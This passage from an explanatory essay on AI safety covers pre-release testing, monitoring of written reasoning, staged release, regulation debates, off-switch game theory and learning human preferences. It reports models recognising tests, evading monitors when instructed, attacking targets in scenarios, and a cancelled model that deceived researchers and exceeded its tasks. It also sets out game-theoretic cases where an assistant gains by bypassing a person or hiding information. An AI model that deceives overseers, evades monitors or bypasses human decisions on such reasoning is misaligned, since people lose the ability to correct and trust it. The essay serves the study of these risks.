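Recognizing a test can also inflate the measured attack rate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model might attack a target it believes is fictional but leave a real one alone, in which case 32% is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer as simulated, although the maintainer was real.

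Different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so an inspector's judgment of whether a new model is an improvement can depend on which tests they use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's scenarios, however, Astra attempted the attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct, because they cover different situations and Astra's suspicions may have raised AISI's figure.

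### Reading what a model writes and what happens inside it

Monitoring can fill some of the gaps that tests leave, because it covers real use. Generally, a second system reviews a model's actions, often along with the reasoning the model writes before acting, and alerts people or blocks the action if something looks wrong. AISI could explain the July attack only because it had the model's reasoning.

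Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being informative. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to, but it saw no evidence that the models were hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, who is "deeply worried" that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring and says this safeguard "has no good substitute now".

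A model can mislead a monitor without trying to. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made the action look justified. This is the weakness in the invented safety case, where the agent's and the monitor's mistakes have the same cause.

Interpretability research tries to get around the problem by studying a network's internal activity instead of its words. Ideally, it would show whether a model had recognised a test, even if the model never mentioned it. Before a safety case could rely on such a tool, researchers would have to measure how often it misses what it is meant to find, for example by trying it on models deliberately trained to have a known fault.

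### Staged release and a withdrawn model

Developers also limit the damage from missed faults by giving a model to a few people first, often their own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the example of an earlier Claude model, which Anthropic put through a 24-hour alignment review before its staff could use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged deployment and monitoring, though testing before release is still necessary. This approach works for faults that people can survive and correct, but it offers little protection against a fault whose first serious effect is a catastrophe, or against a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

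According to OpenAI's account of its preparations for Astra, the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it improved the isolation of its systems, its monitoring and its alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once it had stricter safety and security requirements in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before OpenAI announced a pause, its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

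OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards.

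This is good evidence that testing can stop a dangerous product, even one a company badly wants to sell. It is also evidence that training can fail, since it produced a deceptive model despite OpenAI's efforts to make it safe. But the decision not to sell the model was OpenAI's own, and the company might well have sold it if it had interpreted the same results more generously.

### Certificates or a slower pace

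Russell and Amodei both want to take that decision partly out of companies' hands, but they disagree about what should happen while the evidence is poor. In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that developers have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. Russell replied in the Guardian. According to InternetUA, he argued that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. He gave the example of a new aircraft, which may enter service only after it has passed all its trials and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing bringing out a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests.

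Russell also says that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million per year, but that some heads of AI companies estimate the actual risk at one in ten or one in five. Testing alone can't show that a system meets a standard like Russell's, because by the 3/n rule that would take 300 million years of operation without a failure.

Aircraft makers face a similar difficulty. Regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours, which is impractical, so engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If either of two separate systems can control the plane, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided nothing disables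 both together. Certifying an aircraft therefore relies on a mathematical model of it as well as on tests. AI developers have no comparable model of a neural network, and running a second copy as a backup doesn't help much when both copies have the same flaw.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that relies on evidence developers can produce now. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies, or organisations licensed by those agencies, would test it. Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would check that a company's safety practices work as described. The government could block a model, even one for internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

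Russell noted that Amodei, like him, wants models above a certain level of ability to be certified as meeting set safety criteria. But Amodei gives no figure for "very small", and thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Russell would put the burden of proof on developers and keep a model off the market until they produce adequate evidence of safety, however long that takes. This amounts to a ban if nobody can produce the evidence. Russell accepts that people may have to stop the technology if it becomes unacceptably dangerous, despite the trillions of dollars already invested.

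Critics who favour a pause doubt that Amodei's plan would provide enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, outside tests and evaluators, but expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Lifland's modelling suggests that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, but that making the risk very small would take many years.

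Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 simulated runs. Under Amodei's rules, an agency could consider such a record alongside what evaluators had learned about the model's training and its awareness of tests, and might then approve the model. The record would fall far short of Russell's standard, because even if the model hadn't recognized any of the runs as tests, 300 runs without an attack can't rule out an attack rate of one in 100.

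## Does a machine keep deferring when people are mistaken or know less?

Even after an inspector has approved a model, someone using it may need to stop it. The off-switch theorem shows that a machine has a reason to let a person decide whether to stop it if that person never misjudges a plan and knows at least as much about the plan as the machine does. Real supervisors get tired, misread proposals and can't see everything the machine sees. The machine can still have a reason to defer despite a lot of human error, but differences in knowledge can remove that reason even when the person makes no mistakes.

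### How much error the machine can tolerate

The plan in the earlier example was worth +40 with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3. Acting at once was worth 10 on average, and waiting for a faultless person was worth 28. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

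0.7 × (1 − ε) × 40 − 0.3 × ε × 60 = 28 − 46ε

This is more than 10 as long as ε is below 18/46 (about 39%), so the machine should wait even for someone who gets one decision in three wrong.

The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 35 and waiting is worth 38 − 41ε, so waiting is better only if ε is below 3/41, about 7%. At 99% confidence the limit is 1.5%. The person decides as well as before, but their veto now prevents less harm and their mistakes block more good plans. Whenever acting is better than switching off, the limit is B/(G + B), where, as before, G is the average benefit from the good cases and B is the average harm from the bad ones.

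This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose instead that the machine estimates a 0.95 chance that the plan is good when the evidence supports only 0.7, and that the person errs 20% of the time. The machine calculates that waiting is worth 29.8 and acting is worth 35, so it acts. At the correct probability, waiting is worth 18.8 and acting is worth 10. Underestimating the person does similar damage. If the machine correctly uses 0.7 but believes the person errs 45% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, it acts for an expected value of 10 when waiting would have been worth 23.4.

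People also don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the machine's best choice for any pattern of errors and any beliefs about the plan. They treat a mistaken person as a rational one whose utility function has temporarily changed sign. The machine then needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average value of a good plan and of a bad one, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting if

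B × P(person stops a bad plan) > G × P(person stops a good plan)

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit they block by mistake. In the example, B is 18 and G is 28, so acting without asking is worth 10. Waiting is worth 28 − 9 = 19 if the person never stops a good plan but misses half of the bad ones, and 10 if they approve everything. It is worth only 9.3 if they stop every bad plan but also two-thirds of the good ones. So if asking has no drawbacks of its own, careless approval never gives the machine a reason to bypass a person, but blocking too many good plans can.

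### The toddler and the confident car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze error by modeling the person as noisily rational, making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 20, this person would mistakenly stop the +40 plan 12% of the time and approve the −60 plan 5% of the time. For the machine that gives the plan a 0.7 chance of being good, waiting for the person's decision is worth 23.8, compared with 10 for acting without asking. For the machine that puts the chance at 0.95, waiting is worth 33.3, less than the 35 from acting.

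Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because people tend to overrule it when it is wrong. This gain is small if the machine is already nearly certain, and zero if the person's decisions are unrelated to the plan's value. The second term is what the machine would lose if people overruled it at random. The lightning, for example, stopped 30% of plans worth 10 on average, so the machine lost 3.

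A self-driving car with a toddler on board has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool, and the toddler can't judge its driving. If the car is 95% confident and the toddler's choice is a coin toss, waiting for that choice has an expected value of 17.5, compared with 35 for acting, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

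But a faulty car can reach the same conclusion about a competent adult. If it is wrongly certain that it is driving well, it will treat every press of the switch as a mistake, and after enough presses the adult could seem as unreliable as a toddler. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two cars, so someone has to check the car's confidence against its record.

### Robots that don't take orders literally

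The off-switch analysis assumes the machine's uncertainty without explaining how it arises. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the machine never learns the person's preferences, and reworks the problem so that the machine learns them from the choices of a person with limited rationality. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had already studied a robot that learns from a series of orders and decides each time whether to follow the latest one.

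In their model, each action has measurable features, and the person's preferences give each feature a weight. A coffee's features might be its strength, size and temperature. The person knows the weights and usually orders one of the better actions, but sometimes makes a mistake. One robot always obeys, while another estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest by that estimate. Each robot shares the person's reward, and rounds are independent, so no action has lasting effects.

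Suppose someone who likes strong coffee presses the right button on eight mornings out of ten and the button next to it on the other two. The obedient robot serves the wrong drink twice. A robot that has observed the person's choices on enough mornings can serve strong coffee every time. It does better because it applies the person's preferences more consistently than the person does, which is much the same reason Meehl's equations did better than experts.

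Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best possible learning robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the learning robot also always obeys, which is best only when the person never errs. In simulations with ten actions, ten features and β = 2, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, but the gain took longer to reach because the person's orders were less informative.

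The result can reverse if the robot's model omits something people care about. Suppose the coffee robot considers only the size of each drink and assumes that people want either more coffee or less. If a customer orders a medium, the robot treats the order as a mistake, because a large would be better for someone who wants more coffee and a small would be better for someone who wants less. It therefore never serves a medium. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

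The paper also suggests a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of what is best. For each order, it finds the preference weights that would make that order most probable if it were the only one ever given, then checks whether the order is the best action under those weights. If the model is adequate, nearly every order passes, including the person's mistakes, because some set of preferences would make each of them the right choice. If many orders fail, the fault is probably in the model rather than the person, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

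The test helps separate human error from the robot's own, but it can detect a missing feature only if that feature affects the trial orders. A robot cook that doesn't know about nut allergies could pass if all ten trial orders were for nut-free soup. Carey's counterexample to trial periods of obedience relies on a similar gap. Another limitation is that the simulated people made exactly the kind of random errors that the robot expected. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

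### The price of asking

Deferring also takes people's time. In the 0.7 example, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 23.4, compared with 10 for acting without asking, so the machine should ask only if the time lost is worth less than 13.4. If the person errs 5% of the time and the plan is 95% likely to be good, that limit falls to about 0.95.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that reducing human error can mean burdening people with more questions. People make more mistakes when they have to judge a long plan with many branches. A robot could instead ask about one small action at a time, which is much easier to judge, but then a household robot would ask before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a sofa cushion. Even a faultless person gains only 18 by vetting the plan in the example. If the robot splits the plan into 50 steps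 and each question subtracts 0.5, the questions subtract 25 in total, and the person would be better off without them.

A robot with more than one task also has a reason to ignore a shutdown order. Suppose it has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1, and a person can answer its proposals only with "go ahead" or "shut down". The robot proposes the first action, and the person chooses "shut down". The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round and then proposes the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by allowing a third answer, "wait". A rational person who wanted to hear another proposal would choose "wait", so an order to shut down means that the robot has nothing worth doing.

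The robot's obedience therefore depended on whether a button was missing, although the robot shared the person's payoff throughout. Freedman and Gleave take this as a warning against assuming that proofs about simple games will hold for real machines. They are less worried about how the robots in their examples fail, because these robots typically pause or ask about something else and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. That is reassuring about small departures from the theorem's assumptions, but less so about a machine with a badly wrong model of what people want, which may have no reason to pause.

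### A better result by not asking

So far, the person has at least known whether the plan was good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In this version, the person and the machine each know only some of the facts, and the person reasons perfectly from their own share.

In one example, the File Deletion Game, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant gets some code for the job and checks whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows the answer. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

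| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because an even chance of +3 or −5 averages −1. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because an even chance of −1 or +5 averages 2. Half of all cases are worth 0 and half are worth 2, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

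The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and checking with the person only about modern code. The four combinations are then worth +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. The gain comes from people with version 1.0, who would have refused legacy code that worked on their computers because they couldn't rule out a crash. Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does as well. If both sides knew everything, they would run the code only when it was compatible, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

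Even though the assistant has the same payoff as a perfectly rational person, it does best by sometimes bypassing them. When legacy code is paired with version 2.0, the person would have stopped the assistant if they had known, but they never get the chance. A designer who rewarded only results would train the assistant to bypass people in this way.

### Why informing people can reduce deference

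Giving the person more information would seem to be the obvious remedy. Garber and colleagues show that it can make the assistant ask less. In another version of the game there are three operating systems, all equally likely, and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The assistant's best policy is to ask about both types of code. People whose version begins with 1 always refuse because their average is −0.75. People with version 2.0 always agree. The average payoff is 1.

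Now the person can see the full version number. If the assistant still asks about both codes, people with version 1.1 start to agree, because a possible gain of 3 outweighs a possible loss of 2. Asking about code A used to prevent the loss of 2 on version 1.1. Now people with that version approve the run anyway, and asking only leads people with version 1.0 to turn down a gain of 1. So the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it had kept asking about both.

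Garber and colleagues also prove that more information in total can't lower the payoff from the best pair of policies, but this doesn't mean the machine will defer more. In one of their examples, making the machine less informed leads it to ask less.

The machine can always wait without any loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the person knows, including what they want. Full communication can create either situation. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant could report the type of code and let the person decide, or the person could report the version and let the assistant decide, and either way the payoff would be 2. Because the payoffs are equal, designers who want people to keep control have to choose that arrangement for its own sake. The effect of partial communication is harder to predict. Garber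 and colleagues construct games in which allowing the machine one more possible message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Garber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common such situations are outside constructed examples. But they show that the problem doesn't depend on sophisticated coordination, because similar effects occur even when the person never treats the machine's questions as clues to what it has seen.

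### When a question isn't taken as a warning

Failing to treat a machine's question as a clue can be dangerous when asking also has a drawback. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to quickly pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The floor supervisor can't see this and knows only that such jobs are hazardous 30% of the time.

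A safe job is worth 430 to the supervisor on average and a hazardous one −840, mostly because the stack is likely to fall into the aisle. The supervisor therefore estimates the job's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed. The robot predicts that asking would reduce this value by 100 and wouldn't change the supervisor's decision, so it pulls down the shelf without asking.

If the robot and the supervisor both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, the supervisor would take the question as a warning and stop the job. The robot doesn't know how much this supervisor cares about safety compared with speed, and gives the values above a probability of one half. Even so, asking would improve the average result by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per job. Tong shows that supervisors can learn to take questions seriously over repeated jobs, both from seeing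 what happens and from the robot's questions. But a supervisor who learns from a question responds only on the next job, and the stack may have fallen by then.

The robot in this game can only go ahead or ask. It can't decline the job or report that the bracket is broken, though both would be obvious features to build into a real robot. The example still shows a weakness in approval buttons. A coding agent that asks "May I continue?" before both routine edits and dangerous ones gives its user no reason to look more closely at the dangerous ones.

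### Hiding information from the person it helps

A machine that can't explain something to a person may be able to influence their decision by changing what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. The paper gives three reasons why even an assistant that completely shares the person's goals might do this.

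One reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on what only it knows. Suppose a person wants to install a program that comes in ten versions. Six are available, and two of those work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which two but can only remove entries from the list. If it leaves the list alone, the person has a one in three chance of picking a working version. If it hides the four that don't work, the person always picks a working one. Someone who knows the assistant's rule therefore learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when interference is judged by what the person can learn given the assistant's whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. The assistant also doesn't need to hide entries if it can tell the person what it knows, though in practice messages take time to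 read and people can misunderstand them.

An assistant might also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone has to choose between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for that person between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which the person picks. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But this interference is harder to defend, because an ordinary user wouldn't know the policy and would be choosing between options that don't exist. The assistant doesn't need the trick if the person can state the preference.

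The remaining reason an assistant might withhold information is human error. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. If the person is noisily rational with β = 1, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time with the summary, for an expected value of 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.86, so the assistant should hide the manual.

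This result is fragile. A much more error-prone person (β = 10) gets 2.60 from the manual and 2.39 from the summary, so the assistant should show the manual. The effect also comes from the formula for human error, not from the length of the manual. Under this formula, people choose badly when the options are close in value, even if they have just read which one is better. An assistant that withheld information on this basis would need a very accurate model of its user's mistakes.

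Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a buyer. Each product's value was the sum of two scores. The buyer saw one score for every product, and the assistant saw the other for two of them. When the buyer chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for the buyer. With a more rational buyer, it did better by hiding fewer, because the buyer couldn't use what they knew about a hidden product. When the assistant had no private information, it gained nothing by hiding products.

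Sharing the person's goals can also make an assistant more open. In another example, an assistant tries to install software on a computer that doesn't report errors, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a report, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches on error reporting first, the person runs the experiment only when it will work, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Earlier research found that training on human ratings, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

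Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they filter what users see and let them turn the filter off. That would keep most of the benefit of a shorter list while making it harder for an assistant to hide something for worse reasons.

### When acting alone is good service

In the off-switch game, "acting at once" covers both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch. The two have the same payoff because the game ends there. In practice, if a machine goes ahead without asking but still stops when told, people can interrupt it if they notice a problem in time, which they can't do once it has disabled the switch.

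An assistant that goes ahead without asking can still serve a person well if mistakes do little harm and the person would have accepted its rule beforehand. The File Deletion Game meets both conditions. Running legacy code never loses more than 1, and a person who heard the assistant's rule in advance should agree to it, because it raises their average payoff from 1 to 7/4. They could approve the rule once instead of answering a question every time. But the assistant's calculation depends on the payoffs being right. If legacy code can in fact erase a disk on version 2.0, nobody gets the chance to warn the assistant before it runs the code. Garber and colleagues also note that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so people might still reject a policy that maximises it.

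Overriding an order is much harder to justify, because the machine's estimate of how often people are wrong may itself be faulty. The toddler case can be handled without an exception to deference. Before the journey, a parent or the manufacturer can decide who controls the switch and give it to an adult who can stop the car remotely. The car then obeys whoever has the switch, without judging anyone's competence. This is closer to built-in obedience, such as Nayebi's proposal to rank deference above the task, which also covers cases where the person and the machine have different information.

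In the File Deletion Game, always waiting for the person's decision lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1. But if the assistant can add one word, "legacy" or "modern", to its question, always waiting yields 2, and the person keeps the final decision. Informing people is therefore better than acting for them when a short report can convey what the machine knows. Informing them becomes harder as machines make more decisions for reasons that are difficult to explain. A person who can't follow the reports may approve everything, in which case waiting for approval yields no more than acting alone. If asking then reduced the shared payoff even slightly, a machine that maximises that payoff would have a reason to stop asking.

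## Can a machine learn what people want from people who make mistakes?

To decide when to defer, a machine needs to estimate both what a person wants and how often that person chooses badly. It usually has to infer both from the same behaviour. A traveller who takes the motorway and misses a flight may have misjudged the traffic, or may not have cared much about the flight.

### Two unknowns behind every choice

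Inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule that links people's behaviour to the reward function behind it. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this rule a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most researchers assume that people either choose perfectly or are noisily rational.

How much a wrong rule matters depends on what the machine is for. Engineers who want a robot to copy an expert can tolerate a mistaken account of the expert's motives if the robot copies well. A machine that is supposed to serve someone's preferences needs a correct account of them, because it will act on that account in situations where it has never seen the person choose.

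Some uncertainty about what people want would remain even if they never made mistakes. Someone who takes the back road to catch a flight might value the flight at 10 or at 1,000. If all their other utilities scale in proportion, they would make the same choices either way, so a machine serving only this person can ignore the difference. The uncertainty from human error is more serious.

### One behaviour, three explanations

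Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee from a drinks machine every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the better drink | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| She picks the worse drink | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| She presses the tea button whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching her for another year won't help, because all three predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any R, a planner that ignores R and always produces that behaviour will fit. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Whatever a machine then does, there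 is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that doesn't work for inferring what people want from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour has 1,000 lines. An account in which the person has no goal needs only a few more lines than that, and so does one in which the person wants to do exactly what they do, mistakes included.

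The true account has to produce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines, and it must also state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include this. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the true account to be longer than the empty ones, though they don't prove it. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person who pursues a goal well from one who has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it.

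Yet people judge each other's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". One such assumption might be that people usually choose fairly well in familiar situations.

Knowing how someone reached a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning pair. Someone who could read her reasoning would see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. But they would first have to know what each part of her reasoning represented, which also requires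 assumptions.

The theorem shows that a machine can't learn what people want if it assumes nothing about how they choose. Assistance games already assume noisy rationality, which rules out the perverse tea drinker. The practical question is how accurate such an assumption has to be.

### More evidence for the wrong answer

Suppose a machine assumes that travellers who care about their flights leave on time 90% of the time, and that those who don't care leave on time half the time. One traveller cares a great deal but always underestimates the drive, and leaves late on five trips in a row. In the machine's model, the probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, for a traveller who cares and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for one who doesn't, which is 3,125 times as high. A machine that started with a 99% probability that the traveller cared would now assign about 97% to the opposite. Each further late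 departure would raise that figure and, by the argument of the off-switch game, give the machine less reason to ask.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who makes the same kind of mistake. The student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to a preference for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

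These models are badly wrong, but even a slightly wrong model can lead a machine to misjudge what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward function will be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

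Their explanation uses a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. In a version with invented numbers, a man goes to a party, and the machine assumes that he counts tomorrow 0.9 times as much as today. The true figure is 0.92. The party could be worth 1 to him tonight and have no effect tomorrow, or it could be worth 91 tonight and give him a hangover worth −100 tomorrow. Discounted at 0.9, the second account comes to 91 − 90 = 1, the same as the first, so the machine can't tell them apart. At the true rate, the second account comes to 91 − 92 = −1. A machine that settled on that account and later learned the right rate would try to keep him at home. If the two rates were closer together, a larger pleasure and a larger hangover would produce the same reversal.

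An error about how the world works does similar damage. Suppose a person on ice who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. On the ice, trying to step right has an average reward of 1 under both functions. On dry ground, where the person always moves straight, the same step earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

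Some errors are less harmful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate had already shown that assuming the wrong noise level doesn't change the inferred ranking. If a person's true β is 2 and the machine assumes 10, it will infer utilities that are five times too large but in the right order.

The results about discounting and ice concern the worst case. Few people would take seriously the possibility that an enormous hangover almost exactly cancels an enormous pleasure, and a machine with a sensible prior needn't either. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might restore some guarantees, as long as the true one remains among them, but such a limit is another assumption about what people can want.

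### Learning how people err

If designers can't describe human biases accurately, a machine might learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and the researchers then inferred the goals that would explain that person's moves.

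They compared several methods by how much true reward a machine would collect if it pursued the goals it had inferred. The figures are percentages of the maximum:

| Method | Average over 12 kinds of person | Perfect chooser | Noisily rational chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn the biases first, from tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
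| Learn biases and goals together, starting from perfect choice | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learn both together, starting from nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That method predicted a perfect chooser's moves in new grids more accurately than any other (72.4%, against 63.6% for the runner-up), but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Accurate predictions of what people do are therefore poor evidence that a machine has learned what they want.

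The two successful learning methods had help from either known goals or the assumption that people choose nearly perfectly. Both also assumed that a person errs in the same way across similar tasks. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. With an exact model of the perfect chooser, the machine collected 98.1% of the reward, a bigger improvement than learning the biases usually brought. Shah and colleagues recommend an approach between fixed assumptions and pure learning.

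Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased choices can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect choices do, if the machine has the right model of the bias. This was true of seven of the eight biases they simulated, which included optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. For example, two drivers merge into traffic, and only one of them likes speed. If both plan well, they drive identically. If both are short-sighted, the one who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference.

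The same biases could be harmful when the machine used the wrong model. If it treated a systematically biased person's errors as random, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. But a machine that knew the type of bias, and was only roughly right about its strength, still did better than one that assumed random errors. This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems because Chan and colleagues measured average performance rather than the worst case.

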